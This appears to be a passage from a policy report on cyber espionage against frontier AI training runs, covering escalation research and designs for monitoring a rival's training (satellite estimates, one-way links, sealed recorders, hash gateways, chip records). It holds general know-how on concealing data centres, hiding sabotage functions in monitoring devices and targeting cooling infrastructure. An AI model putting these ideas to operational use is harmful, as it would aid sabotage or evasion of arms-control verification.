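Victims often can't fully justify a public accusation without drawing attention to unfixed flaws or revealing how they detect intruders, according to Sukin and Hedgecock's *Implausible Deniability and Escalation in the Gray Zone* (2026). An unconvincing accusation may also win little support at home. *Cyberattacks and public opinion*, by Jardine, Porter and Shandler, reports an experiment in which 2,025 Americans were less willing to back retaliation when the culprit was less certain, although this depended on whom they suspected. The experiment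 doesn't show how people react to doubt about an intrusion's purpose.

### What shapes a government's reading

Buchanan thinks three things sway officials who discover an intrusion: how much they trust the state behind it, how important the network is, and how much they fear intrusions in general. If American officials found Chinese hackers in a frontier training run, or Chinese officials found American ones, all three would probably push them towards the more alarming explanation.

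The reviewers in the roundtable by Nye and colleagues questioned how much effect such fear has. Rebecca Slayton pointed out that some of it comes from domestic sources, since agencies that want bigger budgets and companies that sell protection gain from alarm. Nina Kollars suggested that doubt about whether hackers work for a state could make governments more hesitant to escalate.

The broadest objection came from Jon Lindsay, who argued that states hit by disruptive attacks or large spying campaigns have usually done little, imposing sanctions, replying covertly or not responding at all. He cited political scientist Jacquelyn Schneider's research on a series of war games. The American officials and military personnel in those games avoided cyberattacks early in a crisis because they seemed too provocative, and later because military force seemed more effective. Lindsay also argued that high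 stakes can even encourage concessions, because a state that learns from an intrusion that its rival would win a war has a reason not to fight one.

Buchanan replied that officials do misread intrusions. In the late 1990s, Russian hackers copied large amounts of material from unclassified American networks, and the deputy secretary of defence told Congress that the country was "in the middle of a cyber war". In 1998 officials feared that another set of break-ins was the prelude to a crippling attack by Saddam Hussein's hackers, but the culprits were three teenagers and a twenty-year-old. Neither mistake led to conflict, which supports Lindsay, but Buchanan worried that officials would be less restrained if they made such a mistake during a crisis.

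### Why intrusions have seldom led to war

Borghard and Lonergan offer reasons for the restraint that Lindsay described. A state that wants to answer in kind may have no access to a suitable target when it needs it, and access doesn't last. General Paul Nakasone, then head of US Cyber Command, said in 2019 that his command's tools "rarely last 6 months". Cyberattacks also usually do limited damage. The hackers who cut off electricity in Ukraine in 2015 affected 225,000 customers for several hours. Like Lindsay, Borghard and Lonergan point out that an attack can end the spying. Leaders also rarely want to answer a cyberattack with bombs, because bombs do much more damage.

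They found two cases in which a government answered hackers with military force: American drone strikes against Islamic State in 2015 and an Israeli air strike on Hamas in 2019. Neither target was a state. They also cite a survey of incidents between 2000 and 2014 in which rivals mostly answered low-level hacking in kind. The Cato Institute, a Washington think tank, examined data from 2000 to 2016 and concluded that cyberattacks neither provoke further attacks nor deter them. interface's *Cyber Red Flags* goes further and describes cyber operations as "pressure relief", a limited action that calms a dispute without settling it.

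Joshua Rovner, who spent a year as a visiting scholar at the National Security Agency and Cyber Command, thinks military theory is the wrong guide to most of this activity. His *Cyber War as an Intelligence Contest* (2019) describes states competing to collect information, use it, undermine each other's morale and alliances, sabotage each other's capabilities and put assets in place for a future conflict. In his view, spying and sabotage are part of the same long contest, and states may quietly tolerate both as a safer substitute for war. He thinks no mixture of threats and promises will stop a rival from collecting information, but that states can deter major attacks on critical infrastructure because the victim's response would be ferocious.

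In a more recent study, Sukin and Hedgecock asked 735 cadets at the US Military Academy how the United States should respond to an attack on its forces in Somalia. They varied whether the attack was armed or digital, and whether the Iranian army, a group it sponsored or an insurgent group with no named sponsor had carried it out. The easier the attack was to deny, the more likely the cadets were to want a response stronger than the attack itself, but the responses they chose were milder overall. The researchers explain that deniable attacks are low on the escalation ladder, where moving up a rung has fairly minor consequences. The result is only loosely relevant to a spy in a training cluster, because every version of the attack caused casualties.

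*Operationalizing cyber conflict escalation* (Arfaoui, Engebretson and Harrath, 2026) classified 54 hacking campaigns from 2007 to 2025 and labelled 33 of them escalatory. It counts escalation that stays well below armed conflict, using criteria that include the campaign's effects, its links to a state and to a crisis, and whether it was sustained. This finding and the earlier work can both be true if states often raise the level of hacking but seldom go to war over it. More hacking would harm a developer even if it didn't lead to war.

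### If officials think the model could be decisive

The victims in this record could usually recover. Borghard and Lonergan note that the South Korean banks attacked in 2013 and Sony Pictures, attacked in 2014, lost files but were soon working again. A government can be patient about such losses because it will have other chances to respond. If officials believed that a rival's next model would give it a lasting military lead, they might not expect another chance. Published proposals to deter AI projects by sabotage depend on governments believing this, whether or not they are right about the model.

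Some of the usual restraints would also be weaker. If each state already had hackers inside the other's training clusters, both would have a target for retaliation. An attacker would still lose its view of the rival's run, but that view is worth less once a government has decided it must stop the run. Rovner doesn't say whether a training cluster is an ordinary target for spies or something states would defend as fiercely as a power grid, and a government could quickly change its mind about which it is.

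Borghard and Lonergan themselves expect the greatest danger where the stakes are high and at least one side wants to escalate. They warn that this side may turn to military force if it has no effective cyberattack ready. In *Preparing the Cyber Battlefield*, Buchanan and Cunningham likewise say that if hacking causes escalation, it will most likely be during a crisis between the United States and China, perhaps over Taiwan. The two governments may also disagree about what counts as escalation. RUSI warns that an adversary may see an operation as more serious than the state behind it does.

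Lindsay's point about concessions could still apply. A government might prefer to negotiate if it learned that a rival could stop its training runs at will. But an implant of unknown purpose proves only that the rival got in, and officials who think they can remove it have little reason to concede.

The existing record is probably a good guide to what would happen if a developer found a spy in an ordinary run and had a clean checkpoint from a week earlier. The developer would lose some computation and might say nothing in public. The record is a much weaker guide to what would happen if the developer found the spy near the end of a run that both governments consider decisive. A spy has the most reason to be there then, and the developer would have the least time to find out whether the spy had done more than spy.

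## Can a run be watched without gaining the power to harm it?

A government that fears a rival's next model can try to learn about it without breaking into the cluster, either by studying the buildings, electricity supply and chip purchases from outside or by asking to install monitoring equipment inside. Outside observation gives the government no way to alter the model, but it reveals only some of what the government wants to know. Equipment inside could reveal more, but the host would need to be sure that it could only be used for monitoring.

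### Measuring a data centre from above

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks the growth of AI, estimates the size of data centres largely from public evidence. Epoch AI's *Methodology* explains that its analysts look for cooling units, backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data centre from a warehouse. They then count the cooling units and the fans on them, because the heat a site can remove indicates how much electricity its computers use:

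power of computing equipment = capacity per cooling unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead,

where the overhead allows for heat from power supplies and lighting. Epoch AI reckons that its estimates fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 per cent of the time. Mistakes about the type of equipment can be much larger. At a Microsoft site in Wisconsin, its analysts took air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and got 1.5 gigawatts, an unrealistic figure for a building of that size.

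Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that a Huawei data centre in Inner Mongolia has 170 megawatts of computing equipment, with a capacity equal to 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips. That is about 7 per cent of the capacity of the largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

Epoch AI puts the speed of each H100 at about 2 × 10^15 operations per second. At 40 per cent efficiency, the whole Horinger site could perform about 5 × 10^26 operations in 90 days, roughly three times what the 500-billion-weight model in the earlier example needs. An American agency could use this to estimate how large a run the site could support, but not to tell whether Huawei was training one model there, training ten, or answering customers' requests. Epoch AI says it sometimes doesn't know who uses a data centre, or how much of it they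 use.

Satellite images also show when builders clear land and put on roofs. The largest sites go from empty land to operation in under two years, so a rival can often see new capacity many months before it is ready. But the images can't show which step a run has reached, how its loss is falling or how well the model finds security flaws.

### Smaller sites and hidden ones

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, examined how small a data centre can be before outsiders stop recognising it.

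| Size in H100 chips | Power | What is visible outside |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large chillers, unusual for a building of that size |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled chillers like those on hospitals and hotels |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air-conditioning units |

Koopmanschap and Barten cite a classifier that found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample of satellite images and missed every smaller one. A frontier run on 50,000 chips would use far more than 10 megawatts, so it should be visible if it happens at one site. However, developers are getting better at spreading a run over several smaller sites. Koopmanschap and Barten also think a state could hide a site of 10,000 to 100,000 chips if it tried, though hiding the larger ones would be difficult.

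Infrared cameras can detect the heat of a working data centre even if its buildings look ordinary. In *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024) consider this promising but note that a state could put the site underground or pump the heat into a large body of water. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) adds that nobody had seriously investigated how easily outsiders could detect data centres on the seabed.

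Electricity use is a weaker clue because smelters and cryptocurrency mines, like data centres, draw power steadily day and night. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an official count of 137 mining sites in the United States alone, some of which use up to 500 megawatts.

Chip sales records show who bought the hardware. According to Epoch AI figures cited by Koopmanschap and Barten, analysts traced 15.7 million of 20.2 million AI chips to the companies that own them, and placed another 1.12 million in China without identifying the owners. Even a complete list of owners wouldn't show where each chip was or what it was doing.

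None of these methods gives the watcher control over a run, but some could help it attack the building. The cooling units and substations that Epoch AI's analysts look for are also sensible targets for a drone. Wasil and colleagues mention that a state might have to steal accurate electricity records from the power company. Its hackers would then have access to the network that supplies the cluster's electricity, and the power company, like the victims of Volt Typhoon, would be unsure of their purpose.

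### Papers and people

Published research is harmless to collect and can explain a method in detail. Meta's paper on Llama 3 even gave the number of interruptions during training. But a developer chooses what to publish, and usually publishes only after the run has finished.

A human source could reveal things that no camera can record, including when managers plan to release the model. Large projects have many possible sources. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) counts 529 named contributors to Llama 3 and 1,254 to Google's Gemini models. It warns that such numbers could fall as AI takes over more engineering work.

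The harm a source could do depends on their job. A planner with no account on the cluster could reveal the release date but couldn't change the training code. An engineer who reports the training loss every morning has the same access as the stolen account described earlier, and the foreign service that recruited her could later ask her to use it for sabotage. A service that recruits a person instead of hacking a computer may therefore still gain the power to harm the run.

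### Why a host might agree to monitoring

Rival states might let each other monitor their training runs if each wanted assurance about the other. Most published designs for such monitoring are meant for treaties that would limit or ban certain kinds of AI development. The monitoring state needs to know whether the host is following the rules, and the designers try to reveal as little else as possible. Even a scheme that worked perfectly might therefore not reveal much of what an intelligence agency would want to know.

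The safest arrangement for the host would be to email the monitoring state a daily copy of the training log. The monitoring state would gain no access to the cluster, but it couldn't tell whether the log was genuine. To check, it would want its own equipment near the chips or a chance to repeat some of the training. The host would then have to confirm that any foreign equipment wasn't an implant. Much of the difficulty in designing these arrangements comes from trying to satisfy both sides.

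### A link that only sends outwards

A one-way network link, or data diode, can carry information out of a cluster but not into it. In an optical version, the inner end has only a light source and the outer end has only a receiver. The host can take the link apart to check this, and can add an optical isolator, which lets light through in only one direction. Because the protection is physical, a software flaw in the receiving computer can't make the link carry data into the cluster.

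The link could also be extremely slow. The million-step training log in the earlier example needs only about 16 bits per second over a 90-day run. At that speed, sending the full 2-terabyte model would take

16,000,000,000,000 bits ÷ 16 bits per second = 1,000,000,000,000 seconds,

or almost 32,000 years. A link like this would let a rival follow the loss every day with practically no chance of receiving the model.

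The training method could still leak, since 2 megabytes of training code would take 12 days to send. The host would have to restrict each message to a fixed format, such as the step number and a rounded loss, and reject anything else. Rounding would also help stop a dishonest employee from hiding information in the last digits of the loss.

A one-way link separates watching a run from the power to corrupt or stop it about as well as any design could. But the host controls everything sent over the link, so a dishonest host could send a convincing log of an ordinary run while training a much better model on the same cluster.

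### Sealed recorders

The monitoring state could make lying harder by putting recording devices in sealed cases inside the data centre. In a working paper for RAND, Baker and colleagues describe sensors that measure the chips' power use, temperature or electromagnetic signals, and network taps that copy a sample of the data passing between chips. Analysts could compare these recordings with what the host says it ran. If the chips used much more electricity than the declared job needed, for example, the host might be hiding another job.

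A power meter shows roughly how much computation took place but little about the method. A network tap records far more, potentially including pieces of the model or its training data, so the host would want trusted computers to analyse the recordings without showing them to the monitoring state.

Baker and colleagues warn that either kind of device could contain hidden functions for espionage or sabotage. They suggest that both states use the same simple, published design, and that the host oversee manufacturing, scan the devices and take a random sample apart. The host could also keep the devices off the internet, which would make it hard for the monitoring state to send a command to many of them at once.

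Like the audit of random segments described earlier, taking samples apart is much better at catching widespread tampering than a few alterations. Suppose a cluster has 100,000 recorders and the host dismantles 300 of them. If 1 per cent contain a hidden function, the chance of finding at least one is

1 − 0.99^300 = 95 per cent.

If only ten of the 100,000 do, the chance is about 3 per cent. Ten could be enough for sabotage, since one slow connection can delay a whole run. The host would therefore do better with recorders that can't interfere even if someone has altered them. A passive optical splitter, which divides a beam of light, can copy traffic without software or a power supply. But many links between AI chips have no convenient place to attach one, and Baker and colleagues say that the most thorough taps would require redesigned hardware.

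### A gateway that sends only fingerprints

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose a device at the point where a data centre connects to the outside world. It calculates hashes of the traffic and sends only those to the monitoring state, while the host keeps the traffic itself. Later, inspectors choose some of the hashes, and the host has to produce the matching data in a secure facility where computers check it. If the host had misreported one record in 1,000, checking 3,200 records at random would expose it with a probability of about 96 per cent:

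chance of detection = 1 − 0.999^3,200.

The host doesn't have to trust the device that sends the hashes. A passive splitter gives the host a copy of everything on the device's outgoing link, so the host can recalculate the hashes and confirm that nothing else was sent. An altered device might still leak information through tiny variations in timing, so the host controls another component that sends the hashes out at regular intervals.

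The rest of the gateway alters traffic as well as watching it. It rewrites parts of each packet (a small unit of network traffic) and changes when packets leave, to stop the host from smuggling out the results of undeclared work. A fault or a hidden command could presumably delay or cut off the data centre's traffic. The design also doesn't limit hidden messages in incoming data. The researchers designed it mainly for a data centre that answers customers' requests, so a training cluster might need a different version.

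They had not yet tested the whole device. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits per second, while a typical link at the edge of a data centre carries 100 gigabits, more than 2,500 times as much. They point out that engineers have already built similar traffic filters that work at the higher speed, and they expect a demonstration to take a small team a few months.

### Records kept by the chips themselves

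The most detailed records could come from the AI chips. Some chips already have secure boot, which is supposed to let them run only system software signed by an approved party. Baker and colleagues describe how such a chip could also sign a record of its work, stating which code and data produced a particular model. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) proposes attaching separate devices to the chips, which could log what information each chip sent to which other chips.

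These records could reveal almost everything about a run, including its code and data. Baker and colleagues propose keeping them encrypted and letting an agreed program read them, so that the monitoring state would learn only whether the host had passed a test. This protection depends on the hardware being secure. They cite Intel's figure of 55 flaws found in 2024 in its own and AMD's versions of the relevant security features.

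Chip records also bring the monitoring state closest to controlling the run. The manufacturer usually decides which system software a chip accepts, but Baker and colleagues say that this authority could pass to the monitoring state. That state might then be able to approve harmful software for every chip in a cluster. Some proposals go further by making chips slow down unless the monitoring state regularly confirms that the host is following the rules, so the state could halt a run by withholding confirmation. Baker and colleagues describe a milder version in which the host's own chips give permission and the monitoring state only sees the requests.

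To be sure that a chip contains nothing else, the host would need to compare its physical layout with a published design. Baker and colleagues list this comparison as an unsolved research problem.

### China's questions about the H20

China has already alleged that an American chip contains functions like these. On 31 July 2025 its internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, summoned Nvidia over "backdoor" (hidden remote access) risks in the H20. Nvidia had designed the chip for Chinese customers, within American export rules. The regulator claimed that tracking and remote shutdown technology built into the H20 made it vulnerable, according to Caixin's *CX Briefing* (2025).

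TRT World (2025) quotes the regulator's reasons. American lawmakers had called for tracking and location features in exported chips, and American AI experts had supposedly revealed that Nvidia's tracking and remote shutdown technology was already mature. One such proposal, the Chip Security Act, was introduced in Congress that May. Its supporters wanted to catch smugglers who took advanced chips to countries where the United States had banned their sale.

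A location check doesn't need an off switch. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, explain that a chip could answer signed messages from servers around the world, which would time its replies. Signals in optical fibre travel at about 200,000 kilometres per second. If a reply arrives within 10 milliseconds, the greatest possible distance is

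200,000 × 0.01 ÷ 2 = 1,000 kilometres.

A chip can delay its answer to seem farther away, but it can't answer faster than that limit allows to seem closer, unless someone has stolen its secret key and answers from another place.

Fortune (2025) reported that Nvidia denied its chips had any backdoor for remote access or control. A customer can't easily verify that denial, because a chip with billions of parts could contain a hidden function. China also wants its companies to buy Chinese chips, so security may not have been the regulator's only concern. Still, if the regulator distrusted a commercial product whose maker denied spying, it would probably be much more suspicious of a device that an American agency had openly installed to report on a training run.

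### Repeating part of the run somewhere else

A state could check a host's claims without attaching anything to the training cluster. The host would declare its code, data and checkpoints, and inspectors would choose a random sample of segments of the run to repeat, as in the audits described earlier. They would repeat them in a separate building that both sides guarded. In Baker and colleagues' version, the monitoring state supplies and secures the computers, while the host controls the exits and blocks any wires or radio signals that could carry secrets out.

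The host would bring in copies and take nothing back to the training cluster, so an altered computer in the building would have no way to change the original run. This protects the run from sabotage almost as well as a one-way link would, and it gives better evidence that the host's declaration is true.

Theft is a greater danger. The building would contain the code, the data and at least some of the checkpoints, on computers from the rival. The host would have to search everyone who left and keep or destroy every storage device. It could also limit each test result to "pass" or "fail".

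If the host agreed, the monitoring state could also use the guarded building to test what a model can do, and leave with only the scores. A hundred 10-bit scores would total 1,000 bits, far too few to carry the weights. Baker and colleagues report that the UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that develops privacy tools. But they expect that capable attackers could break the hardware protection such tests currently use.

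Repeating samples can't reveal a run that the host never declared, so the monitoring state would also need power meters or other sensors to check that the declared runs account for all the computation. A host might invent checkpoints for training that never took place, and researchers are still working on tests to catch this.

### What each design could do to a run

The table compares what each kind of equipment could do to the original training run if the equipment works as agreed and if the monitoring state has secretly altered it.

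| Design | If it works as agreed | If secretly altered | Still missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-way link | Nothing | Nothing, if the outer end can't transmit | A way to show that the log is genuine |
| Power meter | Nothing | Perhaps interfere with the electricity, depending on how it is attached | Accurate estimates of computation from power use |
| Network tap | Nothing | Slow or cut a connection, unless the tap is passive | Taps for the fastest links between chips |
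| Fingerprinting gateway | Delay and rewrite traffic | Possibly cut the cluster off | A working demonstration |
| Records from chips | Depends on who approves the chips' software | Possibly run harmful code on every chip | Hardware that both states could trust |
| Repeating samples elsewhere | Nothing | Nothing to the run, but possibly steal the model | A building and computers that both states could trust |

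Scher and Thiergart wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they examined needed years of research before they could be used. Baker and colleagues found that most of the technical problems on their list were receiving little or no work in early 2025. The gateway design shows that some of that work has since begun, but neither the United States nor China appears to have let the other connect any of this equipment to a frontier training cluster.

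Two governments that wanted monitoring soon would probably have to rely on human inspectors. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose a treaty in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* under which inspectors would at first have continuous physical access to the chips. They acknowledge that verification could leak sensitive information. Inspectors standing beside a server could also unplug it or attach something to it, so the host would want to escort them, as states do with nuclear inspectors.

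Even full cooperation might not end the hacking. Baker and colleagues list national intelligence work, including cyber intelligence, as one of six main ways to check that a state is keeping its promises. A host that accepted foreign recorders and inspectors could still find a foreign implant in its cluster.
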